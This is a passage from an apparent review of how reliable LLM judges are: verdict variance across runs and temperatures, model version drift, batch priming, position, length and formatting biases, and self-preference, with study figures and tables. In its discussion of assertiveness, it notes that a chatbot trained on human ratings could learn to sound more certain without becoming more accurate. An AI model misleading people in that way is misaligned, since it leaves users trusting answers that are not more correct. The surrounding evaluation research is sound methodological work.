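*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports much less stability. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On a given question, an average of 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict.

Flip rates varied widely between questions. The median question had a flip rate of 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but about a quarter of the questions exceeded 20 percent. The highest rate was 56 percent, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the test was harder than most real projects would be. He also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may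 be due to position bias rather than chance.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with random sampling switched on. On part of MT-Bench, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3 32B. Qwen, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of items.

| Study | Judges | Sampling | Consistency of repeated verdicts |
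|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models | temperature 0 | mean alpha 0.943 on MT-Bench |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 3 open models | on | alpha 0.265 to 0.563 on MT-Bench |
| Yagubyan | 2 small OpenAI models | temperature 1 | 13.6% of verdicts off the majority |
| Yagubyan | the same 2 models | temperature 0 | 2.8% and 7.9% off the majority |

Temperature probably explains most of the gap. Two of the studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In Norman and colleagues' test at temperature 0, its individual runs matched its majority verdict on 97.5 percent of MT-Bench items. In Yagubyan's, the match was 97.2 percent at temperature 0 and 86.7 percent at temperature 1. The Llama results also fit this explanation, although they come from different versions of the model. Llama 3.3 had an alpha of 0.954 without sampling, while Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.265 with sampling.

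The measures also differ in that alpha corrects for chance and a flip rate doesn't, so the gap between 13.6 percent and 0.943 can't be read as a difference in quality. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to the way OpenAI's servers process requests. If he also shuffled the answers in that test, their order could be responsible instead.

### What repeated runs can fix

Taking the majority verdict of several runs removes some of the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6 percent of the time. Three runs were enough to reach 90 percent, and 11 were enough to reach 95 percent. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90 percent, and 50 weren't enough to reach 95 percent.

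Yagubyan calls the remaining mismatches "incorrect" because they differ from the judge's own settled preference, which may itself be wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a better standard, human labels. They asked each model whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article and compared the answers with those labels. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

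| Judge | One run with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off sampling made the judges repeatable but no more accurate. The majority verdict of three sampled runs was 1 to 3 points more accurate than a single run, with or without sampling. The best and worst judges differed by 20 points, so on this task choosing a better model would help far more than rerunning a weak one.

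*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a similar result for school essays. Twelve models scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. One or two runs were enough to make a judge's score dependable, meaning that more runs would give nearly the same number. But the judges were less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of the four English essay sets.

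Repeated scoring shows when a difference between two answers is too small to trust. In Yagubyan's pointwise test, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If each answer is scored once and one gets a 9 and the other an 8, that is therefore weak evidence that the first is better. The same judges usually picked a winner when they saw the two answers together.

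### Changes of wording and layout

A judge that always gives the same verdict under one prompt may give a different verdict when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Yagubyan changed "impartial judge" to "fair and unbiased evaluator" in his prompt and added step-by-step instructions. Across ten questions and two judges, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes could be chance, because the answers were closely matched and each prompt had only 20 trials.

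Sunkavalli's larger test suggests that the effect depends on the task. He paraphrased the marking guides and checked whether the judges stayed in the same order from harshest to most lenient. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 for the Portuguese guide and 0.56 for the English ones. A team that picked a judge because it was moderately severe under one English guide might find it harsh under a reworded version.

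The text being judged can also change in ways that shouldn't matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that alters test items and checks how a judge responds. It can add blank lines or indentation, paraphrase an answer, or send the item again unchanged. The researchers tried it on four judges, with about ten items for most tests. The table shows the average rate at which the four judges gave the expected score. PERSUADE consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6, while in HarmBench and FORTRESS the judge mostly answers yes or no to whether an answer is harmful.

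| Change to the item | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, item repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout hurt judges' scores more than paraphrasing does. The HarmBench results support this, since scores fell when only the spacing changed, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm. On PERSUADE, the judges did about as badly with untouched essays as with reformatted ones, so layout doesn't explain their low scores. They may have disagreed with the expected marks. With ten items, one changed verdict moves a judge's result by 10 points, so these figures are better treated as a demonstration of the software than as a ranking of weaknesses.

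### New versions and silent updates

An LLM judge may become unavailable before a months-long project ends. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have seen writing scores fall by 133 points even if the writing was no different. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study, after marking the Portuguese essays but before marking the English ones.

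Agreement with human marks changed along with severity in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same, which would have hidden the change in severity from anyone who monitored only agreement. But a team can notice a change in agreement only if it keeps collecting human marks. An easier check is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

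A judge can become more lenient when its model is updated, though some teams expect newer versions to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had different versions of the same models score machine-learning research proposals. They used models that anyone can download, so they knew exactly which version they were running. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Google's Gemma looked stricter after its update on a small set of specially built test proposals, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a wider sample.

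The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse than a shift in severity because the new version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It also changed 59 percent of the top-ranked 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for Qwen and 39 percent for Gemma. Part of this turnover is ordinary noise, since the temperature was 0.6. The new Mistral still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so the failure was in converting its assessment into a score. A reworded prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the model did not have this problem when it scored code reviews.

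If a new version of the judge shifts every score by the same amount, the project can subtract the difference. If it ranks the items differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce its ranking, and the project has to score everything again. If the judge gives nearly every item the same score, adjustment can't help, and Zhang and Yang advise against using it for that task. They propose checking for all three problems with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before the new version scores anything important.

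A newer release of a model isn't reliably a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Zhang and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. They found only one robust gain in accuracy, between Qwen3's smallest model and the next size up.

All of these changes came with a new name or version number. A company can also change a hosted model without changing its name, and the studies here don't establish how often that happens. Norman and colleagues finished within five weeks and haven't yet retested their judges. *Who Drifted* (2026) had to simulate such changes, either by substituting a smaller model or by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. A project can avoid unannounced updates by using a fixed version for as long as the company offers it, or by using a downloaded model,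 which changes only if the user changes it.

### Other items in the same prompt

An LLM judge does not tire across separate requests as a human rater might, because it handles each one with the same fixed weights. But many projects put several items in one prompt to avoid paying for the instructions each time, so the judge processes each item along with the earlier ones and its own verdicts on them.

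*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Scholer's 2013 experiment, in which people judged documents more harshly after seeing good ones and more generously after seeing poor ones. The model received a search query and a batch of passages to score from 0 to 3. The first four or eight passages were either all irrelevant or all perfect answers. The remaining passages, which human assessors had rated 2, were the same in both versions.

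GPT-4o scored the same passages lower after the good openings. Averaged over the ten queries, the difference was about 0.6 points when four opening passages were followed by four others, and nearly 0.8 with eight of each. For Scholer's raters, the difference was about 0.3 points on a scale of the same length, although the two experiments used different documents and different numbers of them. On a question about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average score fell from 1.74 to 0.88.

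GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 model behaved similarly. The larger Llama 2 model did too with the shortest batches, but it gave slightly higher scores after good passages in the longest ones. All of these results were at temperature 0, so rerunning a batch would mostly reproduce the same distorted scores, and an ordinary repeatability test wouldn't reveal the problem.

The previous verdict also affects newer models. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance.

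Part of this gap is simple arithmetic. Once a good proposal has appeared, it can't appear again, so the proposals that might come next are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals this could account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. Li and Ding's fitted model avoids the problem by giving each proposal its own quality:

P(accept) = σ(quality + β × previous verdict + first-item effect + batch strictness)

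Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the previous verdict counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The estimate of β was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made a judge less likely to accept the next. For two of the judges, verdicts up to three proposals back had an influence. Li and Ding simulated Claude Haiku 4.5 with a β of about −1.06, enough to cut a proposal's chance of acceptance from 50 to 26 percent.

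The judges' strictness also varied from batch to batch, although every batch contained the same proposals. For GPT-5.4-mini, strictness had a standard deviation of about 1.08 in log-odds. In a batch one standard deviation stricter than usual, a proposal that normally had a 50 percent chance of acceptance would have only a 25 percent chance. Of the effects in these experiments, this is the most similar to a human rater being harsher on some days than others, and it would be a serious problem for anyone whose proposal was judged in only one batch.

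Shuffling the items many times and averaging the verdicts usually identifies the best item, but Li and Ding show that it can still mislead when a project compares two groups. In one simulation, the groups had equal average quality, but one was far more varied. Acceptance rates can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so very good and very bad items don't affect the average in proportion to their quality. As a result, the rate at which a standard test wrongly found a difference rose from 18 percent with 30 batches to 55 percent with 150. Fitting the full model largely avoided this error. The problem matters less to a project that only wants to know which group gets more acceptances, because the raw rates show this.

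A judge's answers to different questions about one item may also affect each other. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. They found that the quality of the verdicts depended substantially on how they asked for the verdicts, including whether the judge assessed the whole list in one call or one criterion per call. They measured accuracy against the majority view of three stronger models, so this is evidence about agreement with stronger models rather than with people. Essay marking has a related problem called halo, in which a general impression of the essay affects the marks for grammar, argument and other qualities. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test.

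In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken the influence of earlier passages on the judge's scores by telling it to adopt a personality. An agreeable persona reduced this influence for two Llama 3 models in all eight versions of the test, but never for GPT-3.5. They didn't check whether any persona made the scores more accurate.

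A simpler remedy is to score each item in a separate call. No other item can then affect its score, and the only drawback is having to send the instructions again each time. Human raters can take a break or start a new session, but they can't forget the essays they have already read.

Pairwise comparison can only partly use this remedy, because the judge needs both answers in the same prompt. Each pair can have a new prompt, but one answer in the pair always comes first.

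## How position, length and style sway judges

An LLM judge comparing two answers receives one of them first, and a person comparing two web pages sees one of them on the left. Position has nothing to do with quality, so any effect it has on a verdict is an error. It is harder to tell whether an effect of length, formatting or tone is an error, because a longer or tidier answer is sometimes better.

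### Position bias in people and models

Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained raters two pages of Bing results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. Of the 500 raters who saw the green page on the left, 32 percent preferred it, compared with 21 percent of those who saw it on the right. Across both layouts, raters chose the left page 55.5 percent of the time.

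Experienced raters showed much less of this bias. They gave over 50,000 verdicts on about 5,000 pairs of search results pages, and each page appeared on the left for half the verdicts. Being on the left increased a page's share of the verdicts by about 2 percent. This appears to be a relative increase, because the researchers' significance test fits a split of about 50.5 to 49.5. An effect this small doesn't matter when one page is clearly better, but it can when a company is testing a minor change to its search engine.

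Norman and colleagues showed 21 LLM judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. The share of wins going to one position differed from 50 percent by between 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). Fifteen of the judges were less biased than Bing's untrained raters, but only three matched the experienced raters. The judges and human raters did very different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough sense of scale.

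| Rater | Distance of one slot's share of wins from 50% | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, untrained raters | 5.5 points | not measured |
| Bing, experienced raters | about 0.5 points | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 points | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 18.9% |

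MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen did, but its changes favoured each slot about equally, so neither slot had much of an advantage overall. Many individual verdicts were still unreliable. Some of the changes in verdict were probably ordinary inconsistency, since MiniMax was also one of the least repeatable judges in the study.

The largest figures in the middle column may be too high. If every changed verdict favoured the same slot, that slot's share would exceed 50 percent by half the rate of change, or about 9.5 points for Qwen. Norman and colleagues report twice that. Ties might explain the difference if they counted as a win for neither slot.

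Small, cheap models tended to be the most biased, but a model's maker and release date don't reliably predict how biased it is. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out within weeks of each other but were near opposite ends of the range. GPT-5.4, running without its built-in reasoning, was more biased than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

Soumik (2026) concludes in *Judging the Judges* that position bias has become negligible. He scored five judges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for either position, and all five were within 0.04 of 0. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the second-largest bias in Norman and colleagues' study.

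The findings probably conflict because each of Soumik's test pairs was two copies of the same answer. A judge can detect that the copies are identical and record a tie, so the test shows little about how it handles two different answers of similar quality. Order did affect verdicts in his other data. When he gave each judge MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points.

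### What swapping the order can fix

Swapping works because the position effect helps an answer in one order and hurts it in the other. Let q be the gap in quality between two answers on the Bradley-Terry scale, and b the boost that an answer gets from being first. Then

P(better answer wins when first) = σ(q + b)

P(better answer wins when second) = σ(q − b)

where σ turns a gap on that scale into a chance of winning. If q and b are both 0.4, the better answer wins 69 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The average is 59.5 percent, very close to the 59.9 percent that it would win without any position effect.

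Averaging works less well when the bias is strong. With the same quality gap and a b of 2, the better answer wins 92 percent of the time when shown first and 17 percent when shown second, for an average of 54 percent. The better answer's average stays above 50 percent however large b is, but the quality gap looks smaller than it is. Detecting the gap in this example would take more than five times as many votes.

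A project can avoid this distortion by estimating b along with the quality scores. For Bing's untrained raters, the two percentages correspond to a quality gap of about 1.04 in favour of the white page and a position effect of about 0.29.

Asking for every verdict twice doubles the cost. A project that only compares two systems can ask once per pair and put each system first in half of the pairs. Position then favours neither system overall, although it still affects individual verdicts. In one of Soumik's tests, a human volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, these choices split 14 to 16 between the two styles of answer, adding noise without favouring either.

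Test sets also need the answers in each pair shuffled. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order before using the dataset.

When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, many projects record a tie. Soumik found that this rule raised agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the judge, although only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. People had called 24 percent of these pairs ties, while four of the five judges had called only 3 or 4 percent ties, so part of the benefit probably came from recording more ties.

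On LLMBar, the same rule reduced agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially attractive, so a tie is always wrong. If a judge picks a different winner in each order, one of its verdicts must be correct, but the rule discards it by declaring a tie. Choosing a verdict at random would keep the correct one half the time. The loss therefore comes from the tie rule, not from swapping the order of the answers.

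Swapping the order of two answers can't remove a bias toward a feature of the answers themselves, such as length. A judge that favours long answers will pick the longer one in either position, so its two verdicts will agree. In Soumik's tests, swapping changed the preference for formatted answers by no more than 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Three measurements of length bias

Recent studies disagree about whether length affects LLM judges. Norman and colleagues used the ordinary chatbot answers in MT-Bench to calculate the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was no higher than 0.011 for any of the 21 judges. They conclude that length is a much smaller problem than in 2023, at least with a standard prompt for comparing answers.

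Soumik created pairs of answers meant to differ only in length. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a padded version, averaging 178 words, that added elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
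| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

As a check, he cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. Every judge chose the full version at least 88 percent of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore recognise useful detail without rewarding padding.

The negative scores are weak evidence that some judges prefer short answers. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. The evidence is stronger that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length and Claude did not.

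Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University released the third study, *Auditing the Judge*, in November 2026. They started with pairs of answers on which the judge and people agreed, made controlled edits to the answers, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. Altering the length reversed 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*.

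This reversal rate and GPT-4o's score of −0.04 in Soumik's test can both be right. A reversal rate can count changes in either direction, whereas Soumik's score subtracts preferences for shorter answers from preferences for longer ones. A judge that favoured long answers to some questions and short answers to others could have a high reversal rate and a score near zero.

A reversal rate also needs a baseline, because some verdicts would change even after a neutral rewrite, especially when the two answers are close. Length therefore may not explain all of the 36.6 percent.

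### Natural pairs and rewritten pairs

Two ways of testing for length bias can give opposite results for the same judge. Researchers can measure whether length correlates with winning in a particular collection of natural pairs, or they can change an answer's length in a controlled rewrite and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge adds 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale to whichever answer is longer. In a collection where the longer answers ramble and are on average 0.5 points worse, the bonus cancels the difference in quality. Longer answers win half the time, and the correlation between length and the judge's choices is about zero. But if a researcher pads one of two equally good answers, the judge picks the padded one 62 percent of the time. Conversely, a judge that gives no bonus for length would still favour longer answers in a collection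 where they contained more useful information.

Near-zero correlations therefore don't rule out a length bias. The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 from zero, yet all 21 were between 0 and 0.011. The judges rated the same pairs, so their correlations should be similar, but the range is still narrow. One possible cause is that the judges saw each pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the length difference in the swapped pairs but not the verdict, a real correlation would cancel out.

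Controlled rewrites have a different weakness: they tend to exaggerate how much a bias matters in practice. Soumik's pairs had almost identical content, so only the cue could decide them. Real pairs usually differ in accuracy or usefulness as well. The same 0.5-point bonus that moves an even contest from 50 to 62 percent moves a one-sided contest only from 95 to 97 percent.

Rewriting an answer can also change more than the researcher intends. A model that pads it may add a useful example or bury the main point. Rewrites are best for testing whether a judge responds to a cue, but estimating how many verdicts the cue affects requires natural pairs.

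### Whether people like length more than models do

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, used natural pairs but compared the judges with human voters. They took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a user's vote, and collected verdicts on the same pairs from six LLM judges. Their model assumes that

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answers

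where the features include length, bold text and creativity. A positive γ means that judges reward a feature more than people do, and a negative one means that they reward it less.

For length, γ was negative for all six judges, ranging from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. This means that the judges gave length less credit than Arena's users did, not that they disliked long answers. The researchers found the same pattern on BigGen Bench, where people scored single answers against detailed criteria.

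This result challenges the common practice of adjusting leaderboard scores for length on the assumption that LLM judges overrate long answers. If people give a long answer a bonus of 0.6 and a judge gives it 0.3, removing the judge's bonus would widen the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.6. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to predict users' votes or to measure something users may overlook.

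The researchers describe their estimates as associations because they didn't alter the answers. Users may have preferred the longer answers for their information rather than their length. The gaps were no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at technical questions, but that group was smaller, so real differences could have gone undetected.

### Formatting

Formatting produced the largest biases in Soumik's study. He gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a way of adding headings, bullet points and bold text, and showed each pair in both orders. On his scale, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

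If a judge declared no ties, a score of 0.76 would mean it chose the formatted answer 88 percent of the time. That corresponds to a bonus of 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the bonus were equally large for other pairs, formatting would give an answer an even chance against a plain one that would otherwise beat it 88 percent of the time.

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics (a score of 1.00), but scored only 0.25 and 0.00 for creative writing. GPT-4o's average preference was small, but it favoured markdown for factual questions (0.40) and plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only ten questions.

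Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time. Four of the five LLM judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent.

Two people, one of whom designed the study, are too few to establish how readers in general feel about formatting. With 60 verdicts, the human figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The two people agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, which suggests that the choice was mostly a matter of taste. A judge that picks markdown 97 percent of the time is still far more one-sided than these readers were, but the difference between them and a judge that picks it 73 percent of the time could be due to chance.

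Maia Polo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. All six of their judges gave bold text more credit than Arena's users did, with γ between 0.25 and 0.77. Models therefore seem to give more weight to formatting than people do, and less to length. Arena's users also rewarded creative and engaging answers more than the judges did, perhaps because nobody had told the judges to value creativity.

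*Auditing the Judge* collected 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which the model had disagreed with unanimous human raters, and searched them for common features that people hadn't already suspected. EconoTimes gives the average reversal rate for five of these features.

| Feature changed in the rewrite | Average share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
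| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The figure of 28.6 percent is for lists alone, and the average for all five features is about 16 percent. Lists reversed 39.4 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts, even though the model was almost neutral about markdown in Soumik's test. A possible reason is that rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may make it look more complete as well as tidier.

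### Assertiveness and borrowed authority

A confident tone can mislead people about facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same kinds of requests under different hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of errors, while separate groups rated the answers' overall quality and how assertive they sounded.

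The tone of an answer could also affect how many errors it contained, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones.

The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more errors. This is better evidence of bias than a difference in quality scores would be, because the raters were answering a factual question and ranked the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. The main weakness is that the researchers used their own labels as the standard and knew what they were looking for.

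Overall quality scores make the problem worse. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, although this alone doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. In a separate test, factual errors lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

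LLM judges are also vulnerable to answers that sound authoritative. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including assertiveness, appeals to authority and attractive presentation. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

A test with known correct answers can show that such a preference is a mistake. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a language model to add invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers, without changing their central claims, and to make the correct answers more casual and hesitant. A judge that switches to the wrong answer after these rewrites is making an error. But because both answers change, the switch could be due to the fake citations, the hesitant wording or both.

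Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues compared people and models more directly in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) by giving both the same altered answers, with changes such as fake references and richer formatting. Both groups were vulnerable, to varying degrees, so replacing a model with a person doesn't guarantee protection from answers that only look authoritative. Maia Polo and colleagues list the study among the few that have found biases in human ratings too.

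### Errors and real preferences

Whether it is an error for a judge to be swayed by a cue depends on what the ratings are for. Being swayed by position is always an error, because a chatbot user normally sees only one answer. A preference for bullet points may be reasonable if users will see the formatting, but not if a program will read the answer aloud.

Comparing a judge with people can help distinguish some preferences from errors. If readers are nearly indifferent between two versions but a judge almost always chooses the same one, the judge doesn't represent those readers. But agreeing with people doesn't always mean a judge is right. Crowd workers trust assertive answers too readily, and a judge that copied them perfectly would make the same factual mistakes.

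Length and formatting should count as much as they do for users when the goal is to predict users' choices, but not at all when the goal is to measure accuracy, even if everyone likes them. Many projects collect a single overall verdict, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two they have measured. Asking separately about accuracy helps, but people can't always separate accuracy from preference. Hosking and colleagues found that raters marked answers as less factual simply because they belonged to a different question.

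### Remedies that worked, and by how much

Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge without retraining it. The "step by step" version has the judge analyse both answers before giving a verdict. The "combined" version adds a list of five criteria, runs the prompt with the answers in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or reference label.

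| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, step by step | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
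| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

Step-by-step analysis is the safest choice because it never reduced agreement in these tests, though most of the gains were small. The combined version clearly improved agreement on MT-Bench for three of the judges. It did badly on LLMBar for three, where its tie rule again turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. With the combined version, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more often than any other judge on MT-Bench, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per verdict.

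Biases can persist even when agreement rises. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both preferences remained strong. It also moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, making that judge more likely to reward padding. The combined version gave Claude its highest agreement on MT-Bench, yet its preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. No method reduced length bias for all five judges.

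Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging them. This removes the formatting cue, so the judge doesn't have to ignore it. It also removes any real benefit of a table or a block of code, so it suits comparisons of content better than comparisons of what users will see. Length is harder to equalise because shortening an answer usually removes information.

Another option is to correct the verdicts rather than change the answers. *Auditing the Judge* estimates how strongly each feature affects a judge and subtracts that effect with a regression, without retraining the model. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8 percent of the shifts in preference that the biases caused.

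## Self-preference and errors that judges share

Developers often ask a language model to judge answers that it or a closely related model wrote. Self-preference is the tendency to rate those answers too highly. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct it, and adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

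A judge that picks its own answers 70 percent of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rivals. Later research on this problem followed the approach in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without revealing who wrote which. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its self-preference score was the average probability it gave to its own summary.

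These scores can reveal a bias even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were neutral judges, and both gave GPT-4's summary a 70 percent chance of being better than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's self-preference score would be 0.7 and GPT-3.5's would be 0.3, which add up to 1. In the experiment, the two scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models. A difference in quality can't produce a sum above 1, but different preferences can, since a model that favors short summaries may both write them and rate them higher.

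The researchers suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90 percent of the time after training on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. But the training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could raise both the recognition and self-preference scores.

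In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The other set showed no clear pattern, so the evidence that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them is mixed.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality constant. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by rivals, with each pair shown in both orders,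 and they counted how often the model chose its own answer both times.

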